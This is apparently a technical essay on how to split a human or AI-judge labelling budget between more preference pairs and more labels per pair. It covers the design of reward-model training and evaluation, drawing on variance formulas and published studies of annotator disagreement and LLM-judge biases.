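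Shen and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the datasets as "extremely noise invariant", because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

As the share of flipped labels rose, the models' predicted preference rates moved towards one half but usually did not cross it, so their choices changed less than their predictions. The log loss should produce this effect, because randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels shrinks the target margins without reversing them. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the original model had been overconfident.

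Flipping 30% of labels leaves a label on a nearly even pair with only 16% of its original information about the margin, so a developer would need about six times as many labels to reach the same precision. If accuracy hardly changes after such a loss, the model must have had more labels than it needed for that test, and more distinct pairs would also add little.

Shen and colleagues' experiments with dataset size are consistent with this. Larger datasets often brought no improvement on RewardBench, and 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Size still helped on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF added 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Noise tolerance therefore shows that reward models can learn from single labels, but not that ten times as many pairs would make them much better.

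*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no gain. After the developers curated the data with human checks and AI models, performance rose steadily as they added pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs surpassed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

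Curation changes which pairs enter training as well as how accurate their labels are, so this is not a test of repeated labels. It does show a condition on the advice to buy distinct pairs, because the variance formulas assume that a new pair comes from the same population as the old ones and has an equally informative label. Pairs collected from many sources may not meet either assumption.

### The missing test on human preferences

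No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of labels per pair on human preference data while keeping the total number of labels fixed. *ResponseRank* had suitable data in MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, but it trained on one label per pair and varied only the number of pairs. For testing, it used the majority of all four labels to decide which response should win.

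Researchers could run the missing comparison on the same dataset without collecting more labels. One reward model would train on all four labels for a random quarter of the pairs, about 2,615, and another on one random label for each of the 10,461 pairs. Both would apply the log loss to each label separately, without a majority vote. Intermediate designs with two or three labels per pair would show whether getting a second label for a pair, instead of labelling another pair, does almost no harm, as the regression formula suggests.

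The difference between the two designs might be hard to detect. *ResponseRank* set aside 2,000 pairs for testing, which gives an accuracy near 65% a standard error of about one point. Annotators gave no preference in 26% of their judgements, so the usable sample is smaller. If the gap were one or two points, as in Chen and colleagues' language tasks, a single training run of each design would not be enough to tell reliably which is better.

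The outcome may also depend on what the test measures. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. About ten labels per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of people's answers. Learning which items people disagreed about took 20 to 50 labels per item. These figures show how quickly the benefit of extra labels levels off, but not whether the same labels would have been more useful on new items. They do suggest that a comparison based only on how often a reward model picks the more popular response could miss that repeated labels help the model predict which pairs people disagree about.

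## Why do some evaluation studies recommend many annotators per item?

The studies that recommend many annotators per item mostly measure how closely a model reproduces the full spread of people's answers, and they also estimate the model's answers from samples. Studies that test only which of two models is better on average recommend one label per item, and a preference-based training objective is closer to that case.

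Developers need labels for testing as well as training. They test reward models on held-out pairs, and they compare language models by asking people which model's responses they prefer. Small improvements take many judgements to detect. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that a tester needs about 730 independent judgements for a 90% chance of detecting that one model wins 56% of comparisons.

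Studies disagree on how to divide an annotation budget between more items and more raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, recommend one rater per item.

### Finding the better of two models

Dorner and Hardt consider two classifiers, one more accurate than the other. A tester buys T labels, assigns m of them to each item, and chooses the classifier that agrees with the majority vote on more items. Dorner and Hardt mention reward models as an example of binary classification. In that case, each item is a preference pair, and the correct answer is the response that most annotators prefer.

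Suppose first that every label is correct with probability q, which is above one half, and that all errors are independent. If the better classifier is more accurate by ε, its expected lead on one item is (2q − 1)ε. A majority vote is correct with some higher probability M, so it raises the lead to (2M − 1)ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that the better classifier fails to win to

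exp(−n × lead²/2).

With single labels n is T, and with votes it is only T/m. Voting therefore gives the lower bound only if it multiplies the lead by more than √m. For m = 3, M is 3q² − 2q³, and the lead grows by a factor of

(2M − 1)/(2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q).

This is at most 1.5, compared with √3 ≈ 1.73, and it gets that high only when labels are barely better than guesses. For five labels the limit is 1.88, compared with √5 ≈ 2.24, and for large panels of m labels it approaches 0.80√m.

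But the argument compares two upper bounds, and one might be looser than the other. For a proof, Dorner and Hardt use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of an error shrinks as n grows. If only the better classifier matches the test label on a share x of items, only the worse one matches it on a share y, and they tie on the remaining share z, the chance of an error shrinks roughly like (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ. Dorner and Hardt prove that this chance shrinks faster with single labels than with any m above one, so single labels give fewer errors once the budget is large enough.

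For example, suppose the classifiers are 80% and 70% accurate and the labels are 75% accurate. With 1,500 labels in total, the formula's upper bound on the chance of choosing the wrong classifier is 0.7% with one label per item and 4.3% with a vote of three per item. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single labels also win with small budgets. They checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including some where the vote-based test had only one item, and found no exceptions beyond rounding errors.

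### Where the theorem stops

In the general version of the theorem, label accuracy can depend on which classifier is right. This version requires labels to be at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. That condition can fail if the worse classifier has learned the annotators' typical mistakes.

Suppose only the better classifier is right on 12% of items, where labels are 75% accurate, and only the worse one is right on 10%, where labels are 85% accurate. With single labels, the first group adds 0.060 to the better classifier's lead and the second subtracts 0.070, so labeling more items makes choosing the worse classifier more likely. With majority votes of five labels per item, the figures become 0.0952 and 0.0947, so the better classifier wins given enough items. In the numerical check, however, single labels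 did better in two thirds of the settings that broke this assumption.

A second assumption is that the items on which annotators are close to guessing are not concentrated among those the better classifier gets wrong. Voting does little to improve the labels on such hard items.

Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for testers who must pay for new items and for those who want to know a classifier's actual accuracy. A reward model that picks the more popular response on 80% of pairs scores only 65% against single labels that are 75% accurate, and even a perfect model would score 75%. Single labels preserve the ranking of models but understate their accuracy. They also advise collecting several labels on a small first sample, to find unclear instructions before buying labels in bulk.

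### Translators who rate twice

The same advice applies when evaluators average scores instead of taking a vote. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) prove that repeating an item raises the variance of a model's mean score, just as repeating a pair raises the variance of the loss. They also show that testers comparing two models should give both the same items.

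*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested the choice with real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese machine translation systems. Three translators rated every output. The team then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeated study agreed with the first on the direction of every significant difference the first had found.

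Studies with one rating per output were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents, even though translators often disagreed about individual documents. The correlation between two translators' rankings of the systems on a single document averaged only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. For German, having one translator rate all the systems' versions of a document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs freely.

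The experiment used only expert raters and compared one rating per item with two, so it does not test panels of ten or a hundred, which have been tested only in simulations.

### Simulations with up to 500 labels per item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical distributions to seven datasets of human ratings, mostly about offensive or abusive language. They used these distributions to simulate human ratings and the answers of two models. One model answers exactly as the human population does, while the other's average answer on each item is shifted by a random amount. The team looked for the smallest total number of labels that would show a statistically significant difference between the models, and for the best number of ratings per item (m) at that total.

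They used three metrics:

- mean absolute error (MAE), the distance between a model's average answer and the annotators' average;
- wins, the share of items on which one model comes closer than the other;
- earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of ratings would have to shift to match another.

At a medium level of error, the best m for all three metrics was 100 on six datasets and 5 or 10 on the seventh, Measuring Hate Speech. When the worse model's errors were larger, the best m for MAE was 50 or 100 on the same six datasets and 1 on the seventh, while the best m for wins ranged from 1 to 50.

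*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, studied categorical answers. Accuracy means matching the annotators' most common answer. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between two distributions of answers, and KL divergence penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people choose. The table shows the best m at the smallest number of labels that reached significance.

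| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 1 | 120 | 1 | 200 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1 | 80 | 20 | 300 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2 | 140 | 60 | 100 |
| JobsQ1 (tweets about jobs, 5 categories) | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| JobsQ3 (tweets about jobs, 12 categories) | 100 | 240 | 80 | 500 |

One or two labels per item work best when the metric is accuracy, except on JobsQ3, but dozens or hundreds work best when it is total variation. In their summary, Korn and Welty likewise recommend more items for matching the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. Their general warning against using one to five raters is therefore broader than the accuracy results support.

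Some of the large values are impractical. The best design for KL divergence on JobsQ3 has 500 labels on a single tweet, and the best for total variation on Toxicity has about eight comments. A simulation can work with that few items if the worse model's errors are spread over all of them. But a real model may fail on only a few subjects, and a test with eight comments would probably miss them.

The best number of labels per item, m, also depends on the criterion. For total variation, the confidence interval was narrowest with one to eight labels per item on these datasets, while the p-value was lowest with 40 to 240. Pandita and colleagues also report how often the better model scored better with 2,500 labels, using the distribution fitted to Toxicity.

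| Labels per item | Items | Better model ahead on accuracy | Better model ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

On accuracy, repeated labels made the comparison much worse. Voting hides the weaker model's occasional errors, so both models' scores rise and the gap between them shrinks. The last figure is below half probably because the models often tie on ten items. On total variation, 250 labels per item did almost exactly as well as one, so even this metric gives little reason to buy repeated labels if the purpose is to choose the better model.

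### Why the metric and the sampled answers matter

In these simulations, m is also the number of answers drawn from each model. Raising it from 1 to 100 therefore makes the models' answers more precise as well as the human ones, whereas adding annotators alone would affect only the human answers.

An example separates the two effects. Annotators rate items from 0 to 1, and their ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 0.3. One model predicts every item's mean rating correctly, and the other is off by 0.1 on every item. The tester has 2,500 labels. The table shows how many standard errors separate the models' average errors.

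| Scoring method | 2,500 items, 1 label each | 25 items, 100 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, with m sampled answers per model | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Absolute error, with exact predictions | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Squared error, with exact predictions | 8.3 | 8.3 |

In the first row, the models' answers vary as much as the annotators'. A single answer from the perfect model differs from a single human rating by 0.34 on average, and one from the worse model by 0.35. With averages of 100 answers, the distances are 0.03 and 0.10, so the difference between the models is far easier to see. Most of the benefit of averaging disappears when the models give their predictions directly. With squared error it disappears entirely, and single labels would be better if the worse model's errors varied from item to item.

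Sampled answers can also reverse the result for accuracy. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item, so voting improves only the labels. If each model's answer is the majority vote of three samples, the gap between the models grows too. When opinion is almost evenly split, the combined gain approaches 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which exceeds √3. By this rough argument, triple sampling is worthwhile when fewer than about 71% of answers agree with the majority.

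### Raters who judge many items

The simulations described so far treat labels on different items as independent, but one annotator usually judges many items and may be harsh or lenient on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings instead of fitting distributions. On DICES, where 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, it compared drawing new raters for each item with keeping the same raters throughout. On Toxicity, it kept together each batch of 20 comments that the same people had rated. For D3code, it only drew new raters for each item.

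The table gives the best m at the smallest number of labels that reached significance. The highest m tested was 100, so where the table shows 100, the best m could be higher. Jensen-Shannon distance is another measure of how much two distributions differ.

| Metric | DICES, separate raters | DICES, same raters | D3code, separate raters | Toxicity, separate raters | Toxicity, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
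| Accuracy | 40 | 40 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | never significant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 score | 40 | 40 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| MAE | 40 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 20 |
| Wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| KL divergence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 40 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

Keeping track of raters raised the best number of labels per item (m) for some metrics that use the whole distribution, but not for accuracy. It more consistently raised the total number of labels required. For accuracy on Toxicity, that total rose from 500 to 2,500, while one label per item remained best.

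The best m for accuracy on DICES was 1 in *Forest vs Tree* but 40 here. Rater modelling cannot explain the difference, because the best m here is 40 with or without tracking. The models' answers are votes in both studies, but the studies generate their answers differently, so the best m can change sharply with the assumed pattern of disagreement. A majority target alone does not guarantee that one label per item is best.

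### Which case a training objective resembles

A reward model gives an exact predicted preference rate for each pair, so a developer does not need to sample its answers. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not cover models that give probabilities. Log loss is also linear in the label, so repeated labels cannot increase the expected difference between two models' losses the way they do for absolute error. The objective behaves like the mean score in Zouhar and colleagues' proof.

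This remains true when the developer wants the model to learn the whole distribution of preferences. The KL divergence from a pair's soft label s to the prediction σ(Δ) is

KL = [log(1 + exp(Δ)) − sΔ] − [−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)].

The first bracket is the log loss and the second is the entropy of the soft label, which does not depend on the model. Two reward models therefore differ by the same amount on KL divergence as on log loss, so one label per pair is again the best choice for comparing them. The simulations' finding that 100 or more labels are best under KL divergence does not apply to this comparison.

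Repeated labels are still useful in a test set if the developer wants to find which pairs people disagree on, or to report accuracy against the majority's choice. A developer may reasonably pay for ten labels on each of a few hundred test pairs while buying one label per training pair.

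## What if annotators differ from one another in lasting ways?

If annotators differ in lasting ways, the number of distinct people matters too, and a small team can limit precision more than the number of pairs or labels does. The results for training assumed a new annotator for every label, but someone who likes long answers applies that preference to every pair they judge.

### A third source of variance

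Suppose R people share the work equally and the developer assigns pairs to them at random. The loss on one label is then the overall average plus a shift for the pair, a shift for the annotator and a residual. The annotator's shift is that person's average loss over all possible pairs minus the population's average loss. Its variance across people, V_rater, was previously part of V_label, so V_label = V_rater + V_residual. The residual includes annotators' inconsistency and their individual reactions to particular pairs.

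Averaging over n pairs leaves V_pair/n. Each person's shift enters all of that person's labels, so only averaging over R people reduces it, to V_rater/R. The residuals are different for every label and average down to V_residual/(nm). The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(L) ≈ V_pair/n + V_rater/R + V_residual/(nm).

The formula is approximate because workloads are rarely equal. If one person does half the labeling and 19 others share the rest, the middle term is about as large as it would be with four people doing equal shares.

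Writing k = T/R for the number of labels per person gives

Var(L) ≈ (m·V_pair + k·V_rater + V_residual)/T.

For a fixed number of labels, reusing an annotator therefore lowers precision in the same way as reusing a pair. If each label comes from a new annotator, k is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

In the earlier example, 90% of annotators prefer the first response on clear pairs and 60% prefer it on contested pairs. Suppose the population contains two equally common kinds of annotator. One kind chooses the first response on 95% of clear pairs and 80% of contested ones, and the other on 85% and 40%. Their average losses are 0.40 and 0.60, so V_rater is 0.1² = 0.01, only 4% of the variance of a single label. V_pair is still 0.030, and V_residual is 0.20.

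| People (R) | Pairs (n) | Labels per pair (m) | Total labels | Standard error of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0229 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.0224 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.0225 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0049 |

With 20 annotators, buying ten times as many labels lowers the standard error by only about 2%, whether the labels go to new pairs or old ones. Hiring ten times as many annotators while keeping the total number of labels the same lowers it by 63%. A team of 20 can easily contain 13 people of one kind and 7 of the other, and collecting more labels from the same people won't correct that imbalance.

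The gradient has the same problem. The between-pair term vanishes at the optimum of a well-specified model, but the rater term doesn't, because a team that leans one way pushes the parameters that way. If every margin is equally sensitive to a parameter, the gradient's standard error for 10,000 single labels is 0.028 with 20 annotators and 0.004 with 10,000 annotators. So the earlier conclusion that only T matters for a well-specified model also requires a new annotator for every label.

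### Which differences between people matter

Let p_h be the probability that annotator h prefers the first response of a given pair. The population's preference rate p* is the average of p_h over all annotators. Annotator h shifts the loss by −E[(p_h − p*)Δ], where Δ is the model's margin and the average is over pairs, so a lasting difference affects the loss only if it is related to the margin.

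Some annotator habits therefore average out. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, reports that the share of comparisons in which an annotator chose option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. If part of that spread comes from a habit of favouring whichever option is shown first, shuffling the order makes the habit average out, because the model's margin is then positive as often as negative. A preference for long answers does not average out if the model's margin also depends on length.

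Differences can be larger when annotators give scores. In the same study, average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 across annotators, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the usual pooled objective drops the annotator's identity and so confuses differences in how people use a scale with differences in quality. It estimates a correction for each annotator and pulls that estimate towards the group average. This can stop a harsh rater from distorting the comparison between two responses, but the developer still cannot tell from this how the group's average differs from that of people who were not hired.

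### A team of fewer than 20

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the developers, produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. That comes to around 100,000 annotations, or an average of at least 5,000 per person. With the example's variances, 100,000 labels from 20 people would estimate the average loss about as precisely as one label from each of 480 people.

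The true figure could be much better. V_rater is unknown for this team, but the team's procedures probably made it small. Annotators followed written guidelines for each pair, used search engines to check facts and prioritized objective questions with little controversy. Personal taste has little influence on judgments such as whether a piece of code runs.

However, a strict protocol can make annotators agree without making them representative. The developers acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. Any bias the annotators shared could also have spread well beyond their own labels, because the team used those labels to guide AI judges and to train a model that helped filter millions of other pairs.

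V_rater/R is the variance from drawing R people at random from the population whose preferences the developer wants. If the developer recruits from only part of that population, increasing R does not remove the resulting bias.

### Crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs

Jha compared two such groups, MultiPref's crowdworkers and its experts. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time, counting ties as an answer. That includes the 9.2%, mentioned earlier, where the groups chose opposite winners.

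Those figures do not by themselves show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences, because each panel had only two people. If both groups had the same preference rate of 0.75 and ties were not allowed, panels that were both unanimous would still choose opposite winners 18% of the time by chance.

The models' win rates are better evidence of a lasting difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so if all annotators were interchangeable, label noise would typically change a win rate by at most 1.2 points. The excess could come from a real difference between experts and crowdworkers, or from a few annotators in either group who labeled many comparisons.

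Despite these shifts, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. That was partly luck, since two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. The estimated chance of such a change rises to 86% with ten models spread over the same range of win rates, and to near certainty with twenty.

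Jha suggests that lasting differences between annotators affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models train on individual labels instead of averages, but calls this a conjecture. Based on the gradient formula, the effect seems to depend on the kind of disagreement. If crowdworkers differ from experts in one direction on some pairs and in the opposite direction on similar pairs, the differences cancel in training much as they do in a ranking, but if crowdworkers consistently give more credit for length than experts do, the reward model will learn to do so too.

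### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

The developer may also want to learn about lasting differences between annotators instead of only averaging them out. For that purpose, the number of labels per pair matters less than whether the dataset records who gave each label.

A preference rate of 0.75 on the necklace pair could arise in several ways:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer |
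|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the long answer 75% of the time | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Half choose it 90% of the time, half 60% | 37.5% | 33% |
| Three quarters always choose it, one quarter never do | 37.5% | 0% |

Many pairs with one label each, all from different people, can identify the average preference as a function of the prompt and responses, but they cannot distinguish these three populations. A hundred labels on the necklace pair from a hundred different people cannot distinguish them either, because in all three populations each label is an independent draw with a 75% chance of favouring the long answer.

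Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that asking the same people again does separate the cases. The rate at which people disagree with each other, minus the rate at which they disagree with themselves, equals twice the variance of p_h. In the table, this difference is zero in the first row and 37.5 percentage points in the last. They also show that forced choices can hide people who have no preference, and that only an option to abstain would reveal them.

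This method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tastes. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make an unsure annotator appear to have a firm preference. The method also needs many labels to measure one pair. The simulations used 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeats.

### When the average preference is the wrong target

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) explains why a developer might need to know how preferences vary. It assumes that each type of person follows the Bradley-Terry model with its own scores, and that the developer wants a single model that maximises the average score across people.

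In one example, everyone scores the first response 0.5. For the second response, 90% of people give a score of 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. The first response has the higher average score, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins 56% of comparisons because votes don't record how much stronger the minority's objection is than the majority's preference. DPO would therefore favour the second response even with unlimited labels.

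Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score from anonymous labels. They also show that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of people's score differences from such labels. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses over the data points, as maximum likelihood and most training methods do.

The proof uses the same linearity as the earlier variance calculations. For a candidate variance V, any loss on a single label y can be written as yρ₁(V) + (1 − y)ρ₀(V), where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the losses when y is 1 and 0. Averaging over people replaces y with p*, so the average loss depends on the population only through p*. Two populations with the same preference rates therefore give the same estimate of V, even if their opinions are spread differently.

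### Linked labels from one person

Shirali and colleagues need two labels from the same person to estimate the spread, but the labels can be on different pairs. They train a model to predict the probability that one person prefers the first response in both pairs. If people who choose long answers on one topic also choose them on another, the two labels are correlated, and the model can learn that pattern.

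They then give this model the same pair twice. Its prediction, J₁, estimates the average of p_h². Reversing the responses in the second copy gives J₂, an estimate of the average of p_h(1 − p_h). The sum J₁ + J₂ is p*, so

Var(p_h) = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

In the middle row of the necklace table, J₁ is 0.585 and J₂ is 0.165, so the variance is 0.585 − 0.75² = 0.0225. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average score difference gives a variance of scores of 0.80, which matches the true value to two decimal places.

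The conversion is only a first-order approximation, though, and it is inaccurate when a few people feel very strongly. In the example with the offensive response, it gives a variance of 0.67, while the true value is 10.9. The joint model must also generalise from labels on two different pairs to the case where both pairs are the same.

This design needs each person to label at least two pairs, but each pair can still have a single label. Unlike collecting many labels per pair, it need not reduce the number of distinct pairs. Most annotators label many pairs anyway, so the developer only has to record who labelled what. Some datasets lose this information. Jha notes that HelpSteer2's public release has no annotator identities.

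Having linked labels is not enough if training ignores the links. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a method achieves. With utilities between 0 and 1, and one comparison per person, this ratio is at least

(λ/2)(1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)),

where λ measures how strongly differences in utility affect people's choices. At λ = 5 the ratio is 2.5, so in the worst case a method achieves only 40% of the possible utility. The same bound applies to standard RLHF when each person gives two or more comparisons, because RLHF pools them as if they came from one typical user.

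Methods that do use the links can recover more with every label. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study repeated comparisons of two models by one person on one task. They write the person's score difference as an infinite series:

log(p_h/(1 − p_h)) = Σ [p_hᵏ − (1 − p_h)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

One label is enough to estimate only the first term, and each additional label from the same person allows an estimate of one more term. For someone with a rate of 0.75 and a true difference of 1.10, the estimate averages 0.50 with one label, 0.75 with two and 1.01 with five. The number of repeats needed to rank models whose average utilities differ by at least g grows only in proportion to log(1/g). In an early 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, 90,000 users had cast 240,000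 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and not necessarily on the same task.

Having several people judge the same pair can also help if the developer knows each person's type. Shirali and colleagues give a loss that finds the best policy when every type labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which everyone agrees. They prove that with more than three types, any such loss that trains the language model directly must discard the other pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores makes use of those pairs, but requires enough labels from each type.

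*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preference rates unchanged. Adding two coarse labels per response, for whether it passes a low bar and whether it passes a high bar, sets the scale. The method improved results on four datasets with divided preferences, including MultiPref. But its variance does not distinguish people who disagree with one another from people whose own judgments vary, so the method does not replace linked labels.

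### Noise or part of the target?

Some developers treat disagreement within a pair as noise, which makes sense when a question has a correct answer. About three quarters of the pairs in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* data were classed as objective. Human curation with the team's full protocol raised its reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. In early experiments, the team noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text formatting, though they describe that finding as under-studied.

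The opposing view, which motivates the pairwise-calibration loss described earlier, is that disagreement is part of what a model should learn. This is persuasive for questions of taste or values, where the minority has made no mistake. But Saravanan and colleagues point out that lasting disagreement can also come from annotators understanding the instructions differently, in which case the right response would be to improve the instructions.

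Both views can be right about different pairs, and anonymous labels don't show which one applies to a given pair. If the developer only wants the average preference rate, wavering and lasting differences are both sampling noise, and one label per pair is enough. If the developer wants to weigh the strength of people's preferences or personalise the model, the differences between people are part of the target, and labels from the same person must be linked. A developer who has not decided can collect one label per pair, have many people label two pairs each, and record who gave each label. In the example, having each person label two pairs instead of one raises the standard error of the loss by only 2%.

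## What changes when the labels come from AI judges?

Repeated labels usually help even less with AI judges than with people, because much of a judge's error is the same on every call and different models share many of their errors. If one model labels every pair, its consistent biases never average out, just as a single human annotator's wouldn't. Extra calls on a pair can still help if they change something that affects the answer, such as the order of the responses.

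| Source of the extra labels | Errors that average out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls to one judge | random variation between calls | effects of wording and order, and the judge's bias |
| New wordings or response orders | call variation and effects of wording and order | the judge's bias |
| Different models | call variation and errors peculiar to one model | errors the models share |

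### Repeated calls to one judge

Suppose that a judge, given a fixed instruction and response order, picks the first response on a share q of its calls. The average of m independent calls approaches q as m grows, but the developer wants the human preference rate p*. The expected squared error of the soft label is

(q − p*)² + q(1 − q)/m.

More calls shrink only the second term. On the necklace pair, p* is 0.75. If the judge picks the long answer on 95% of calls, the error is 0.088 with one call and 0.045 with ten, and it never falls below 0.04. If the judge had the same bias on all similar pairs, a model trained on its labels would approach a margin of 2.94 instead of 1.10, regardless of the number of calls per pair.

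The value of repeated labels also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the judge's output is. At temperature zero, a judge gives nearly the same answer every time, so V_label is close to zero and the intraclass correlation is close to 1. The design effect is then close to m, so ten labels on one pair give about as much information as one.

Labeling new pairs averages out more of an AI judge's error than calling the judge again on the same pair, because opposite errors on similar pairs cancel in training, as they do with human annotators. Neither method removes a consistent bias toward long answers.

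### Changing the wording or the response order

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* measures how much wording, order, the interaction between them, and variation between repeated calls each contribute to the probability that two random calls to a given judge disagree. Its experiments show the judge every item under several wordings and in both orders, with repeated calls for each combination.

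The main source of variation differs between judges. Variation between repeated calls made up 76% of the total for one Qwen model and 88% for GPT-OSS, whereas response order was the largest source for Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeating the same call would help with the first two judges but do little for the others.

Lowering the temperature makes a judge look more reliable than it is. Lowering a Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the variation between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but increased the variation due to prompt wording from 0.011 to 0.054 and the variation due to response order from 0.055 to 0.178. If a judge slightly favors the first response under one wording and the second under another, a lower temperature turns each slight preference into a fixed answer. At temperature 0, 929 of Qwen's four-call votes, with two calls in each order, ended in a tie.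 In 905 of those ties, Qwen picked the response it saw first on all four calls.

Reversing the order can be an exception to the rule that a fixed number of labels should go to distinct pairs. The rule assumes that labels on the same pair are independent, but labels from opposite orders err in opposite directions. Suppose the judge picks the first response with probability q + δ in one order and q − δ in the other. The average of two labels with independently chosen random orders has variance q(1 − q)/2. With one label from each order, the variance is

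[q(1 − q) − δ²]/2.

For a fixed number of labels T, labeling each pair in both orders gives a gradient covariance of (2B + W − D)/T, where D is the average of δ²∇Δ∇Δᵀ. Labeling each pair once in random order gives (B + W)/T, so using both orders is better when D exceeds B.

In the example with clear and contested pairs, suppose the judge's average rates match the human ones, and the order of the responses shifts them by 0.1 on clear pairs and 0.2 on contested pairs. With ∇Δ = 1, labelling half as many pairs, each in both orders, lowers the variance of the gradient by about 15%. For the loss, where between-pair variance is larger, it raises the variance by about 2%. The reduction also depends on the smaller set of pairs still covering the population well. A developer who prefers single labels should at least randomise the order.

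### Asking different models

Suppose that m judges label the same pair. Let σ² be the variance across pairs of one judge's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. This ρ is not the intraclass correlation from earlier, although the algebra is the same. The sum of the m errors has m variance terms, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

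[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

If the m judges were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The effective number of judges, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the m correlated ones. For positive ρ, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. The table uses ρ = 0.3.

| Judges (m) | Variance of the average | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
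| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.53σ² | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.37σ² | 2.70 |
| 32 | 0.32σ² | 3.11 |
| unlimited | 0.30σ² | 3.33 |

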